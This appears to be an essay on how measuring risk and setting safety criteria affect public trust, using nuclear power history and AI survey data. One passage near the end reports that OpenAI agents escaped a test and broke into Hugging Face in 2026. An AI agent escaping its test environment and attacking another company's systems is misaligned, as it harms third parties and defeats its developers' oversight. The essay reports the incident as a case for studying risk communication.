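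O'Donovan and colleagues support this explanation. They complain that scientists and policymakers have often blamed mistrust of new technologies on public ignorance, although social research has shown this to be wrong. They also note that evidence about new technologies is usually uncertain, and advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing. On that view, someone who doubts an AI company's safety claims may understand the situation well.

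Kieslich and colleagues similarly point out that European law leaves companies to assess much of the risk of their own AI products, and that assessors rarely have to ask the people affected how much risk they would accept. When the researchers surveyed 488 Germans about AI in legal advice and mediation, participants identified a wide range of risks and weighed them against benefits such as cheaper access to justice.

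Probability still matters to a public concerned about consent. Nobody can get individual consent from everyone a power station or a new medicine might affect, so society would have to give up both if every imposed risk were unacceptable. A limit on expected harm would help people who worry mainly about the odds. People who object to having had no say would also want to know who set the limit and whether they could have changed it.

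### Why trust is easier to lose

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argues that conflicts over risk come less from public ignorance than from a political system that steadily destroys trust. Slovic asked students to imagine news about a nuclear plant near their homes and rate how much it would change their trust in the plant's managers. They expected bad news to reduce their trust much more than good news would increase it.

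He offers several reasons. Bad news is usually a definite event, such as a leak or a lie, whereas good news is often just another year without an accident. People also tend to find sources of bad news more believable. Once they distrust a company, they avoid dealing with it, so they have fewer experiences that might change their minds.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also considered how much of the pattern people's existing beliefs could explain, since someone who already dislikes a technology may give more weight to news that agrees with them. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's later trust depended on both their initial trust in the nuclear or food industry and whether the news was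 good or bad.

Most Americans start with little trust in the leaders of AI companies. If that distrust affects how they read good news, a company that announces it has passed a safety test may convince only those who already trusted it. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, conclude from decades of research that people trust those they see as knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. AI companies can easily demonstrate knowledge, but an independent assessor would probably be seen as more honest, especially if the company couldn't choose or dismiss the assessor.

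### Did measurement calm fear of nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the best-known test of whether measuring a danger and agreeing on limits calms fear. Experts quantified the danger, an accident followed, and the US regulator then published its safety goals.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the team, which used event trees and fault trees to trace how small failures could combine. The team estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1-in-20,000 chance of melting each year. With 100 reactors, that would mean one meltdown every 200 years on average, and the team expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. The study's summary put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

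In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The group couldn't tell whether those probabilities were too high or too low. It also criticised the summary as a poor description of the full report. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the core melted. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the 1975 estimate implied about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown. One accident doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but it must have looked wrong to anyone who remembered only the 1 in 5 billion figure.

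The study had identified small leaks and operator errors as important sources of danger. It was more useful as a list of weak points to fix than as reassurance, and the same may be true of AI risk models whose overall estimates are uncertain.

Kasperson and colleagues judge that the radiation released at Three Mile Island is unlikely to kill anyone. The accident still devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter rules, and increased opposition to reactors around the world. They think it may even have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

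In August 1986 the Commission published safety goals under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, or to their risk of dying from cancer. The average American then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allowed an added risk of about 5 in 10 million. The goals guided the regulator and weren't a legal limit for each plant, but they set a clear threshold for a measurable harm, and AI still has no equivalent.

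CBS News asked Americans over several decades whether they approved of building more nuclear plants, at first in polls with the New York Times.

| Year | What had happened | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Reactor Safety Study published two years earlier | 69% |
| 1979 | Accident at Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986 | Explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union | 34% |
| 2008 | Safety goals in place for 22 years | 57% |
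| 2011 | Meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan | 43% |

Accidents clearly coincide with the falls in support for nuclear power, but any effect of the measurements or the goals is much harder to see. This series began after the Reactor Safety Study came out, so it can't show whether the study reassured anyone. Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, four months before the Commission published its goals, so support might have recovered simply because memories of the explosion faded. Fuel prices and worry about climate change also affected support in later years.

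Supporters of criteria could argue that the safety goals came too late, after an overconfident estimate had already damaged trust. Sceptics could reply that most Americans had probably never heard of the goals, and that another foreign accident cut support again despite them. The goals were also about deaths, so they didn't address objections to radioactive waste or to who had to live near a plant. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare the US with a similar country that had the same accidents but never set any goals.

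The comparison with AI is also limited. Reactor engineers had failure records for valves and pumps, and a reactor stays much the same for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

### What Australians say would raise their trust

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, which surveyed 933 Australians. Nine in ten said that measures such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

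People who tell a pollster that an audit would reassure them are predicting their own feelings, and nobody has observed the effect. The answer is easy to give, but when the first audit reports are published, they may never hear about them, or may hear only about the company that failed. A better test would measure trust in several countries before and after one of them makes testing compulsory, and compare the changes.

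Some of the answers are more informative because the questions involved a trade-off. 80% favoured a ten-year delay in advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers come closer to a criterion than answers to the usual questions about concern, because they show how much risk people would tolerate for a particular benefit. But the survey supplied the probabilities, and nobody can estimate them reliably in real life.

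The survey also found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares that standard with forecasts of catastrophe and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 300 people on each plane, that would be roughly 550,000 deaths a year. But the AI figure is based on forecasts of a disaster that may never happen, whereas airlines' safety records count actual deaths. Noetel calls it the risk Australians "currently face", which could easily make readers think AI is already killing people on that scale.

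A standard borrowed from aviation would also need a unit. Passengers face about a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, but it isn't obvious whether an AI limit should apply to each conversation, each model or each year. People who agree that AI should be "as safe as flying" could therefore disagree as soon as they tried to measure its safety.

### When honest measurement raises fear

Measurement can reassure people only if the results are good. If the officials in the town with the leaking solvent test the water and find three times the permitted amount, the residents will be more frightened, with good reason.

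OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 improved measurement by giving researchers a real case to study and leading OpenAI to build a new test. Before the disclosure, someone could dismiss the idea of AI agents escaping a test and attacking another company as speculation. The disclosure also gave the public a frightening example of an unfamiliar system that its developer had failed to control. Slovic's work suggests that people would treat such an event as a warning of worse to come, even though it killed nobody.

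The disclosure could also have pushed fear and trust in different directions. A reader might become more afraid of AI agents but think better of OpenAI for admitting what happened. Another might decide that a company that loses control of its agents shouldn't be building them. We can't tell how common each reaction was from the Reuters/Ipsos polls from August and September, because both came after the break-in.

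Better reporting can make a danger seem to grow when it is shrinking. Suppose AI agents cause 40 serious incidents in one year and companies report 10% of them, so the public hears about four. A new law then requires reporting. The next year there are 20 incidents, but companies report 80% of them, so the public hears about 16, four times as many as before, even though the actual number has halved. Regulators could reduce the confusion by warning people in advance to expect a jump, and by publishing the number of incidents together with how often people used AI agents.

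Voluntary disclosure can also put an honest company at a disadvantage. If bad news damages trust more than openness repairs it, a developer that reports its incidents may look more dangerous than a competitor that hides them. Compulsory reporting under common definitions would make that comparison fairer, because every company would have to count the same kinds of incident. Some companies would still be tempted to hide an incident, but any company caught doing so would have to explain both the incident and the cover-up.
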